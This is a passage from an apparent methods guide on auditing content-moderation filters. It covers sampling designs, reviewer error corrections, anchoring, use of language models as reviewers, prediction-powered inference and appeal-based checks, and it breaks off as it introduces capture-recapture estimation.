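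Wei and colleagues measured the possible savings in a simulation. Their study concerns recall, so they sampled posts that a filter had left up, not those it had removed. They used about 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not. Their filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It caught only about a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic.

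The researchers wanted to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, or about 0.8 percentage points. A simple random sample needed 2,247 labels. They then had a language model score the remaining comments, divided these into eight equal groups by score, and labelled 50 from each group as a pilot. After using the pilot to approximate Neyman allocation, they needed about 940 labels in total. With ideal groups and allocation, which would require knowing the answers beforehand, 353 would have been enough. Adding too many groups was counterproductive because each group needed its own pilot.

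The savings were smaller on real discussions. The researchers estimated that stratified sampling would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42% in six Reddit communities. Their model was trained to recognise personal attacks using data from a different community, which may have made its scores less useful.

Scores may also save less work in an audit of removals, because the filter has already selected posts with high scores and the remaining differences are less informative. In the example above, the best split by score would save about 27% of the reviews. A second model that judged the posts independently might save more. Wei and colleagues consider precision "statistically simple" to estimate and recommend a random sample of the posts that the system identified. For a first audit, a simple random sample with a guaranteed minimum for each language is probably good enough, and using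 fewer weights reduces the chance of error.

### Copies and other groups of similar posts

Copies of one post can make a simple random sample less precise than it needs to be. In the invented week, the filter removed 100,000 posts, including 10,000 copies of a permitted cartoon and 2,000 other mistakes. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 copies of the cartoon, but the exact number varies by chance. The ordinary confidence interval accounts for this variation, and the standard error is 1.03 percentage points.

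If software can identify the copies of the cartoon beforehand, auditors can put them in their own stratum. They might review 100 copies and 900 other removals, the split a simple random sample would produce on average. The standard error then falls to 0.44 points. Proportional allocation helps far more here than it did with the two languages, because the filter was wrong about every copy and only about 2% of everything else.

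This smaller error applies only to that week's removals. The 10,000 wrongful removals of the cartoon all came from one bad entry in a match bank, and next week there may be no such entry or a much worse one. An estimate of the filter's future performance is therefore less certain than the interval suggests.

A different problem arises when auditors draw whole groups, for example by selecting 100 accounts at random and reviewing ten removals from each. Because those ten tend to be alike, the tenth review adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss. If each group contributes *k* posts, it is:

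1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

The quantity *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if posts in a group are no more alike than posts in general, and 1 if the removals in each group are either all wrongful or all correct. With *ρ* at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 reviews give about as much precision as 270 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 2.3. Auditors who use the ordinary formula will report an interval that is much too narrow. They can usually avoid this by drawing individual removals from the full list.

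### Detecting a change after an update

To find out whether an update changed the wrongful-removal share, auditors need samples from before and after it. If the shares are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the number of reviews needed in each sample is about:

7.85 × (*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *w*₂)) / (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²

The value 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 550 reviews before the update and 550 after it, while a rise from 4% to 5% takes about 6,750 in each period.

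A filter's precision depends on what people post, so a difference between the two samples may still come from a new topic, such as an election or a war, rather than from the update. The platform can rule this out by running both versions of the filter during the same week, with posts randomly divided between them.

If both versions can score every post, reviewers can also concentrate on the posts where the versions disagree. Suppose the old version removes a million posts, 40,000 of them wrongly. The new version would leave up 50,000 of the million and remove 30,000 other posts. Reviewers sample both sets and estimate that 40% of the 50,000 and 10% of the 30,000 are permitted. The new version would therefore avoid 20,000 wrongful removals and add 3,000, reducing the total from 40,000 to 23,000. Reviewers can estimate this change without judging any of the 950,000 posts that both versions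 would remove.

Not every change follows a planned update, so platforms also need to sample continuously. Pinterest draws a sample every day, and its system alerts staff when the weekly average shifts by more than a set amount. Dobi and colleagues calculate that the smallest change they can reliably detect between two separate weeks is about three quarters of a single day's margin of error. They call this a best case, because errors on neighbouring days are often related. For an audit with 150 reviews a day and a wrongful-removal share of 4%, the smallest detectable change would be about 2.4 percentage points. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, inconsistent labels and changes in what people post cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, so extra reviews alone may not help.

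Combining more days makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect changes. If the share doubles from 4% to 8% for the last week of a 30-day period, the 30-day average rises only to 4.9%. According to Torabi and colleagues, experts at Facebook considered 30 days the longest period over which major changes in prevalence would still be noticeable.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose auditors review 250 removals a week, the true share stays at 4%, and they raise an alarm whenever the result falls outside the range expected in 95% of weeks. Over 52 weekly checks, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter limit could reduce this chance to about 5%, but it would raise the upper threshold for an alarm from 6.4% to about 8.1%. If the true share doubled to 8%, the auditors would detect the change in the first week less than half the time, compared with about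 four times in five under the looser limit.

A better compromise is to keep the looser limit and draw a fresh sample of 1,000 posts from the same week after each alarm. The auditors announce a change only if the new sample also falls outside its expected range. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false announcement during the year drops from 93% to about 12%, and the follow-up samples add about 2,600 reviews to the 13,000 they already do.

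## Reviewing the sampled posts

After auditors draw the sample, human reviewers decide whether each removal was right. They will make mistakes, and reviewing more posts does not necessarily cancel those mistakes out. If reviewers tend to accept whatever the filter did, a sample of 10,000 will be as misleading as a sample of 1,000, though its narrower confidence interval will make it look more convincing.

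### Preparing the posts

Reviewers need to see each post as it appeared on the platform, along with the context saved when it was removed. TSPA's undated guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes errors in which a reviewer judges the available information correctly, but other relevant information is missing. A slur can look like an attack until the reviewer sees that the user was quoting someone else's insult to object to it.

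Reviewers need a video's sound and text as well as its pictures. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 social media videos that professional reviewers had labelled for advertising risks. In 11% of the risky videos, the warning signs appeared in only one of the text, the picture and the speech, so someone looking at still frames could miss them. Those reviewers watched no more than the first minute of each video. Reviewers in an audit should be able to watch all of it, because the part that broke the rules may come later.

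Sometimes nobody can restore a removed post's context, for example because another user has deleted the post it replied to. Reviewers should then be able to choose "cannot tell". Auditors can treat these posts like ones missing from the sample.

Reviewers apply the rules in force on the day of the removal. Suppose a platform relaxes a rule in June, the audit covers May, and the new rule permits 30 of the 1,000 sampled posts. Judging those posts by the new rule would add three percentage points to the wrongful-removal share, although the filter was right to remove them under the May rule. Reviewers who work with the new rule every day may apply it out of habit, so their screens should show the old wording. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026). When a rule changes, experts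 relabel the same posts under the new version to see which verdicts change because of the rule alone.

Reviewers should check each post against all the rules, not just the one the filter applied. If the filter removed a scam as nudity, the platform gave the user the wrong reason, but the post still broke the rules. Auditors can count such cases separately from wrongful removals.

### Hiding the filter's decision

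Reviewers should not see the filter's decision or score, another reviewer's verdict, or the outcome of any appeal. This information can anchor them, pulling their judgment towards it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this effect with 410 online workers, who matched excerpts from community discussions to a list of themes. Without help, majorities of the workers chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%.

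The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its average score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. An audit could similarly overstate a filter's accuracy if reviewers knew what it had decided. The effect may be smaller for trained moderators who apply written rules, since choosing themes is quite subjective and the workers were not specialists. But the suggestions did not save the workers any time.

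Automated reviewers need the same precaution. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave language models wrong labels along with material to classify. The labels prevented 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgments into errors.

Hiding the decision achieves little if reviewers know that the filter removed every post they see. Auditors should therefore mix in posts that it left up. A random selection of those would be mostly obviously harmless, so it is better to choose posts that scored just below the removal threshold. The display should also hide view counts, because a post blocked at upload has none. TSPA similarly warns that test cases in ordinary review queues work only if they look exactly like the other cases.

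With 500 such posts among 1,000 removed ones, a reviewer who knows the proportions can still guess that a given post was removed, but can't be sure. The verdicts on the extra posts don't count towards the wrongful-removal share. Reviewing them adds 50% to the work, and the experiments on anchoring did not test this step, so an auditor short of reviewers might reasonably use fewer extra posts.

### Two reviewers and an expert

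Two people should judge each post separately. This catches slips and shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies of large discussion communities on Reddit. When two moderators reviewed the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other. The moderators' verdicts also differed from what had happened to the comments in 26% to 28% of cases.

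*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities. Moderators took conflicting actions in about one case in seven, and nearly half of these disputes involved a bot. Disagreement is probably more common than this, because the logs record a dispute only if a second moderator stepped in.

The percentage of posts on which reviewers agree can be misleading when wrongful removals are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 removals and each calls 40 of them wrongful, but only 20 of these are the same posts. They agree on 960 posts, or 96%, yet each confirms only half of the other's findings. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

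*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.04² + 0.96², or about 0.923. Kappa is therefore 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two reviewers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), reviewers who looked for scams among tweets agreed more than 97% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.25.

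When the two reviewers disagree, someone else has to decide. In theory, even a third reviewer who is no more accurate than the first two helps a great deal. If each reviewer independently recognises 90% of wrongful removals and mistakenly calls 3% of rightful ones wrongful, a majority of three will recognise 97% of wrongful removals and misjudge only 0.3% of rightful ones. Only about 6% of posts would need the third review.

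Taking a majority vote helps less in practice, probably because reviewers misread the same posts or share a misunderstanding of a rule. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with a majority of three, using experts' verdicts as the standard. In two policy areas, the majority correctly identified about three percentage points more of the violations, and the share of permitted posts it wrongly flagged was 1.3 to 1.9 points lower.

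It is therefore better to have an expert in the rules settle disagreements than to add another ordinary vote. The expert should not have judged the post before. Wykop, a Polish social site, applies this principle to appeals. *BAN-PL* (2023) reports that five moderators independently judge each user-flagged item, and that moderators who took no part in the first decision handle any appeal.

Experts should also recheck some posts on which both reviewers agreed, since two people can make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement with low accuracy as a sign that reviewers have misunderstood a policy and need retraining.

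Koshy and colleagues tried to reduce the work with a model that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and sends only those to a panel. On one dataset, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them would have. On another, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to achieve this. An audit could save some second reviews this way, but it would miss errors in posts where the model wrongly predicted agreement.

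### Google's paper on auditing reviewers

In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) of Google proposed ways to find out where human reviewers make mistakes. They used a synthetic dataset in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products to check whether companies were marketing them to suitable groups of people.

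The researchers first measured the share of products on which all the reviewers agreed, then calculated Fleiss' kappa for each question. The overall kappa was about 0.47. Of the four questions with published results, three had values of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40. The fourth had a value of 0.09, which means the reviewers agreed barely more than chance would predict. The researchers suggest that this question may be badly designed. In a content audit, a kappa that low might mean that a rule is badly worded.

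A chi-squared test then checks whether the answers to each question are related to the reviewer's final classification. If the correct classifications are known, other standard tests can show whether one team makes more errors than another. These methods are sensible, but the synthetic data provide no evidence about how well Google's own reviewers perform. The agreement measures also can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers share.

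The researchers ask whether reviewers do worse when they can see earlier verdicts, but do not test it. The best test would randomly assign reviewers to see those verdicts or not. Where auditors cannot change the process, the researchers suggest difference-in-differences, which uses past data. Suppose one team starts seeing earlier verdicts in March and its error rate rises from 6% to 9%, while another team's process stays the same and its rate rises from 6% to 7%. Subtracting the second team's rise from the first's gives an estimated effect of two percentage points, assuming both teams would otherwise have followed the same trend. Auditors of a filter usually control the review, so they can run the randomized test.

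### How reviewer error distorts a low rate

Even a small rate of reviewer error can greatly change the result when few removals are wrongful. Take the platform with a million removals, 40,000 of them wrongful, and suppose its reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful removals but also call 3% of rightful ones wrongful. If they reviewed everything, they would reach these verdicts:

| | Removals | Reviewers call wrongful |
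|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Rightful | 960,000 | 28,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 64,800 |

The true share of wrongful removals is 4%, but the audit's estimate would be 6.48%. Rightful removals outnumber wrongful ones 24 to 1, so when reviewers mark 3% of the rightful ones as wrongful, they add far more cases than they miss. If the filter made no mistakes, the estimate would still be 3%.

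With these reviewers, the audit overstates the share of wrongful removals when the true share is below about 23% and understates it when the true share is higher. If 77% of a filter's removals were wrongful, as in one reading of the leaked Facebook figure for Arabic, the audit would report about 70%. The audit also understates improvements. If a platform cut its true share from 8% to 4%, the reported share would fall from about 10% to 6.5%.

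Meta acknowledges that the people who label its samples make mistakes in both directions, but says that these mistakes typically do not affect its precision figures. The error rates in this example would affect them. Facebook's reported precision of 91% for the first half of 2026 implies that 9% of removals were wrongful, but the true share would be about 6.9%. Meta could show whether its figures are affected by publishing its labellers' error rates.

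Auditors who know the reviewers' error rates can correct the result with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Let *s* be the share of wrongful removals that reviewers recognise, and *f* the share of rightful removals that they call wrongful. The reported share *p* is then:

*p* = *sw* + *f*(1 − *w*)

Solving for the true share *w* gives:

*w* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

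In the example, this is (0.0648 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), which equals 4%.

The formula assumes that the expert verdicts used to measure *s* and *f* are correct, and that reviewers make errors at the same rates in the sample as in the posts the experts checked. If the experts checked mostly simple spam but the sample contains a lot of satire, the correction will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure error rates on a random part of the same sample. The share of wrongful removals can differ between the checked posts and the sample, as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both.

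Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so the corrected result needs a wider interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainty from the main sample with the uncertainty about *s* and *f*. The core of their calculation is:

variance of *w* = (*V*ₚ + *w*²*V*ₛ + (1 − *w*)²*V*_f) / (*s* − *f*)²

Each *V* is the variance of the estimate in its subscript. For a sample of 1,000 and a true share of 4%, the approximate margins of error are:

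| What auditors know about the reviewers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | ±1.2 points |
| They make mistakes at exactly known rates | ±1.8 |
| Experts checked them on 100 wrongful and 2,000 rightful removals | ±2.0 |
| Experts checked them on 100 wrongful and 500 rightful removals | ±2.4 |
| Experts checked them on 100 wrongful and 100 rightful removals | ±4.1 |

The number of rightful removals matters most, because the term for *f* has a weight of nearly 1 while the term for *s* has a weight of 0.0016. With only a few, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to software that judged film recommendations, with one error rate based on three examples, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction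 also becomes unstable when reviewers can barely distinguish the two kinds of case. If *s* is 50% and *f* is 40%, dividing by the difference of 0.1 makes any error in *p* ten times as large.

The correction can also require many expert reviews. If 4% of removals are wrongful, experts would have to review about 2,500 at random to find 100 wrongful ones, which would give a good estimate without the other reviewers. Experts could review fewer posts if ordinary reviewers went first. In a sample of 1,000, ordinary reviewers would call about 65 removals wrongful. Experts could then recheck all 65 and a random 200 of the other 935, without knowing which group each post came from. Each wrongful removal that the ordinary reviewers missed among the 200 would count as 4.7. With these 265 expert reviews, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

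### Posts on which experts disagree

Experts still disagree about some posts after seeing the full context and discussing the wording of the rule. These posts are better put in a separate category, because forcing a verdict would make the result look more certain than it is. If the experts agree that 30 of 1,000 sampled removals were wrongful and 950 were rightful, but remain divided over 20, the audit can report that 3% were clearly wrongful and 2% were disputed. The share of wrongful removals in the sample is then between 3% and 5%.

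This range does not include sampling error. To include it, the auditors can take the lower end of the confidence interval for 3% and the upper end of the interval for 5%, which gives 2.1% to 6.5%. Platforms might be tempted to move embarrassing mistakes into the disputed category, so reviewers should have to name the words in the rule that support each reading, and auditors should always report the size of the category beside the main result.

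Written rules reduce disagreement between reviewers, so Facebook's 2019 point about ambiguous posts does not make every wrongful-removal share meaningless. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers judged Arabic Facebook posts twice, once by the company's Community Standards and once by their personal opinions. Kappa was 0.52 under the written rules and 0.37 for the opinions. Since 0.52 is still only moderate agreement, the objection that such a share is meaningless has some force for difficult posts about a war.

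It applies less strongly to other kinds of content. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, but 0.71 for identifying adult content. Alipour and colleagues found that trolling and organised attacks by outside groups, where the user's intent matters, were more common among disputed cases on Reddit, while spam and formatting violations were more common among undisputed ones.

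Ambiguity affects some conclusions more than others. If experts agree that 3% of removals were wrongful and remain divided over another 10%, the wrongful removal rate is between 3% and 13%. That range is too wide to rank two similar filters, but it is enough to reject a claim that less than 1% of removals are wrongful. If experts are divided over 40% of the removals under some rule, the rule is probably too vague for a filter to enforce without human review. A platform that trains its filters on human labels also can't easily argue that such labels are too unreliable for an audit.

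### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review far more posts than people can. Tian and colleagues report that Pinterest cut the cost of labelling samples more than 30-fold when it replaced a majority vote of three people with a language model. Whether the model's verdicts are good enough depends on the model, the rule and the instructions.

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The models agreed with the platform's moderators on 84% to 98% of posts. For rudeness, their agreement was 84% to 91%, compared with 83% to 92% between the humans in the study. The posts were all English text without pictures, links or surrounding conversation, so the results may not hold for harder material.

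High agreement may still not be enough for an audit. The models recognised 95% to 98% of the posts that all the human reviewers considered rude. In an audit, a model with that accuracy would misclassify 2% to 5% of clearly justified removals as wrongful. If the true share of wrongful removals were 4%, this error alone could be as large as that share.

Dobi and colleagues compared more recent models with a single trained reviewer, again using expert verdicts as the standard. The table shows the difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, in percentage points:

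| Reviewer | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three language-model reviews | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Majority of three people | +3.4 | +2.7 |

The best single model was slightly better than one ordinary reviewer, but three people were better than any model. Tian and colleagues tested mostly older models and likewise found them about as good as one non-expert and worse than experts.

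The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With one prompt, GPT-5 found 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single person did, but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the permitted posts. With another, it found 10.3 points fewer of the violations and wrongly flagged slightly fewer permitted posts. Auditors should therefore choose the model and prompt in advance, so that a platform can't try several combinations and report the result it liked best.

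A cheap model can be much worse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million comments on news articles. It flagged 65% of the comments with a toxic reference label and 19% of the rest, for a kappa of 0.25.

Models also have trouble with cases that people disagree about. Alipour and colleagues found that models matched moderators' final decisions less often in disputed cases than in undisputed ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Bluesky's full moderation policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. When their decisions differed, they cited different parts of the policy in support. Gemma's citations were judged better in 51% of these disagreements, which is close to chance. A second model's disagreement can therefore help identify posts that need expert review, but it is a poor basis for deciding those cases.

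### When the reviewer resembles the filter

A language model can also share the filter's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

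A different type of software may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such judgments and found that the two made many of the same mistakes.

This matters more as platforms replace older classifiers with language models. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the models' known difficulties. If a filter removes a sarcastic post because it takes the words literally, a similar model reviewing the post may well approve the removal for the same reason.

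Testing the reviewing model on ordinary posts will not reveal whether it shares the filter's errors. Suppose a model recognises 90% of permitted posts in a general test and wrongly clears 1% of posts that break the rules. Among posts that the filter wrongly removed, it recognises only half, because it misjudges many of the same posts. If the true wrongful-removal share is 4%, the model's reviews will give an estimate of about 3%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with the 90% from the general test would then lower the estimate to 2.2%, further from the true share. Auditors need to test the model on removed posts, including ones that experts have found to be wrongly removed. A model from a different company may share fewer of the filter's errors, but auditors still need to test it this way.

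### Combining machine and human verdicts

Prediction-powered inference lets auditors use many machine verdicts without having to trust them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method, which makes no assumptions about how the model works. The auditors draw a large random sample of removals for the model to judge and a smaller random sample for both the model and people. The smaller sample shows how far the model's result is from the human one, and the auditors adjust the larger result by that difference:

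estimate = model's share in the large sample + (people's share − model's share in the small sample)

Suppose a model labels 5.0% of 50,000 removals wrongful. People then review another 1,000 removals and find 40 wrongful (4.0%), while the model labels 46 of the same 1,000 wrongful (4.6%). The model's rate is 0.6 points too high in the small sample, so the estimate is 5.0% − 0.6 points = 4.4%. If 34 of the model's 46 cases are among the 40 that people found, the margin of error is about 0.9 points. The human reviews alone would give 4.0% with a margin of 1.2 points.

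The method can backfire with a poor model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's verdicts a weight, *λ*, that depends on how useful they are:

estimate = people's share + *λ* × (model's share in the large sample − model's share in the small sample)

With *λ* at 1, this is the original method, and with *λ* at 0 the auditors ignore the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the model is biased. The next table compares the model above with a worse one:

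| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Called wrongful by people, of 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Called wrongful by the model, of the same 1,000 | 46 | 65 |
| Called wrongful by both | 34 | 30 |
| Model's share in the other 50,000 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Original method | 4.4% ± 0.9 | 4.3% ± 1.3 |
| Best value of *λ* | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Estimate with that *λ* | 4.3% ± 0.8 | 4.1% ± 1.0 |

With the original method, adding the worse model makes the result less precise than using the human reviews alone. With the right weight, even this model helps a little. The better model makes 1,000 human reviews about as informative as 2,500 without a model.

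The human sample has to be random and come from the same list as the machine sample. If people review only appeals, or only posts that the model finds difficult, the adjustment will not apply to the rest unless the auditors know each post's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two samples differ in kind. It also treats the human verdicts as correct, so if reviewers' errors turn a true rate of 4% into 6.48%, it will give a more precise estimate of 6.48%.

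### Protecting reviewers

Removed posts include beatings, sexual violence and animal cruelty, and Levi and colleagues note the documented harm to people who review such material. Double review exposes at least two people to each post. Auditors can at first blur images, show them in greyscale and mute the sound, as long as reviewers can restore the original when a detail might decide the case. Auditors can also limit how long anyone works on violent material and provide psychological support.

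Reviewers should be free to skip a post, but someone else then has to judge it. If skipped posts dropped out of the sample, it would underrepresent the most disturbing removals, and the filter may be unusually accurate or inaccurate on those.

The Oversight Board expects language models to spare reviewers some of this harm, and Pinterest already uses human review mainly to check its model. With the better model in the example, people would need to review about 400 posts to get the same precision as reviewing 1,000 without it. If two people reviewed each video in a sample of violent videos, that would mean about 800 viewings instead of 2,000, plus those needed to settle disagreements.

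## Using appeal records beside the sample

Users choose which removals to contest, so appeal records can't show what share of all removals is wrong. These records can still establish a minimum number of mistakes by the filter and expose a fault that a random sample would probably miss.

### A minimum that holds whoever appeals

Each time a platform reverses a removal because the filter misapplied the rules, it identifies one wrongful removal. The number of these reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, no matter who appealed or why. If very few users appeal, this minimum will be low but still valid. Agarwal and colleagues use it to check the error budget.

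Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals and *e* the share of reversals that did not correct a mistake. The error budget is *b* (a letter that stood for an appeal rate in the earlier formula). The platform missed its target if:

(1 − *e*)*R* / *D* > *b*

Suppose a platform with a 3% budget removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If all the reversals are genuine, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrongful. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes, so the platform exceeded it unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not genuine. The platform can publish this threshold without knowing *e* exactly, and readers can judge whether that many reversals could have had another cause.

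If the margin is smaller, the platform should measure *e*. Reviewers can judge a random sample of successful appeals again, without knowing that the appeals succeeded. If they find that 30 of 300 reversals did not correct a mistake, *e* is probably no higher than about 13%, and the minimum in this example falls from 4.7% to 4.1%. A value of *e* for the whole platform may not hold for one language or rule, because reviewers may be more generous for some than for others.

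Even fairly careful reviewers can produce a high *e*, since most appeals concern rightful removals. In the earlier example, the imperfect reviewers mistakenly reversed only 5% of the rightful removals that users appealed, but these mistakes made up 1,440 of the 6,240 reversals, so *e* was 23%. Wrongly rejected appeals are less of a problem because they lower the minimum but can't make it false.

The platform can run the check every day. The number of reversals from a month's removals can only grow, so later appeals can't undo a breach. A platform that will end up with 47,000 reversals will pass 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, and one that will end up with 150,000 will pass it at 20%. Unlike weekly sampling, this check uses a complete count, so running it often does not add false alarms.

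### When the check stays quiet

In the first month of the running example, the platform reverses 6,000 of its 1,000,000 removals, or 0.6%. This is below the 3% budget for wrongful removals, so it raises no alarm, although 4% of the removals are wrongful. Users would have to appeal more than 75% of the wrongful removals to push the reversal rate above 3%, and they appeal only 15%. The next month, the share of removals that are wrongful doubles to 8%, but the reversal rate stays at 0.6%.

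In Language B, which fares worst, 12% of removals are wrongful but the platform reverses only 1%. The check gives the least protection to people who rarely appeal, a limitation Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

Sometimes the check could not have raised an alarm. If users can appeal only 2% of the removals under a spam rule, at most 2% of those removals can be reversed on appeal, even if the filter is wrong every time. Agarwal and colleagues would call this result "uninformative" to distinguish it from one where an alarm was possible.

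A platform can reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals, so a drop in reversals doesn't necessarily mean that the filter is making fewer mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review. If the software that handles appeals shares the filter's faults, reversals will stay low even when the filter makes many mistakes.

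### Matching reversals to removals

The count must include only reversals of removals in *D*. Suppose a platform removes 2,000,000 posts in January and 500,000 in February, 2% of them wrongly in both months. In February it reverses 20,000 of January's removals and 2,000 of February's. Dividing all 22,000 reversals by February's removals gives 4.4%, which exceeds a 3% budget even though the true rate is 2%. The platform should instead count only reversals of February's removals, whenever those reversals occur.

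Published appeal figures are rarely enough to establish a minimum error rate. In the EU, Facebook's restorations under its fraud rule equalled 13% of removals. This would establish a minimum error rate of 13% only if every restoration corrected a mistaken removal from the same period. The figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the error rate was that high.

The platform must also count each removal only once, even if the user appealed twice. Its log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk restorations, such as those made after it withdraws a faulty filter. Agarwal and colleagues consider a mismatch between the two sets of records the most likely cause of an alarm, so staff should rule it out before blaming the filter. Finding a mismatch is still useful, because a platform that can't match its reversals to its removals may not know which removals its published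 error rate covers.

Reviewers must also apply the standard used in the original decision. TSPA notes that appeal figures can spike after a rule change when platforms judge appeals under the new rule. Those extra reversals belong in *e*. The check also doesn't suit a platform that restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt, unless the auditors are equally lenient.

Appeal reviewers and audit reviewers must also see the same evidence, which is harder to ensure. Meta lets users explain a post when they appeal. The Oversight Board reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of those users gave context, and a third of those who did said the post was a joke. An appeal reviewer might restore an insult after learning that it was a joke between friends, while an audit reviewer who saw only the post and the replies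 would call the removal rightful. The platform should treat such reversals as part of *e* unless its audit also considers users' explanations.

Finally, the platform must set the budget before it sees the results, and the budget must apply to the removals in question. If the 3% is a goal for the long-run average, one month at 4.7% doesn't show that the platform missed it.

### Comparing reversals with the audit

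The platform could test the filter by comparing the number of genuine reversals with the audit's upper limit for wrongful removals, and raise an alarm if there were more reversals than that. In the earlier audit that found 40 mistakes in 1,000 reviews, the limit was about 54,000.

Agarwal and colleagues built this check, then showed that it does not test the filter. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can exceed the audit's upper limit of 54,000 only if the true number of wrongful removals does too. In that case, the audit's limit was too low. With a valid 95% interval, this happens in at most about 2.5% of audits, whether the filter is good or bad.

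If the filter gets worse, a sound audit will detect the change, and its upper limit will rise. Suppose the wrongful-removal share doubles to 8% and reviewers find 80 mistakes in the next sample. The upper limit is now about 98,500 wrongful removals. Even if every user with a wrongful removal appealed and won, there would be only 80,000 reversals, which is below the limit, so the check would not flag the increase.

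An alarm can still reveal a problem with the measurement. Suppose the audit's reviewers tend to accept whatever the filter did and find only five mistakes in 1,000 removals. The upper limit on total mistakes is then about 11,700. If the platform has made 15,000 genuine reversals, the reviewers probably missed many mistakes, or the platform drew the sample from the wrong list. Some of the reversals might also be for removals the audit didn't cover. Chance can also cause an alarm, especially if the platform repeats the comparison for many languages and rules. With 20 independent comparisons, the risk of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%.

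To test the filter, the platform should compare the audit's interval directly with the 3% budget. The interval, 2.95% to 5.4%, just includes 3%, so it doesn't establish a breach. A sample of 1,475 with the same share of mistakes would establish one, because the lower end of its interval would be 3.1%.

Agarwal and colleagues also consider comparing reversals with an upper limit from an earlier audit. This could show that the filter had become worse, but they don't work out how to account for uncertainty in both periods and changes in what people post or appeal, which the calculation must do.

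### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and an auditor could try it with appeals as the first catch and the audit as the second:

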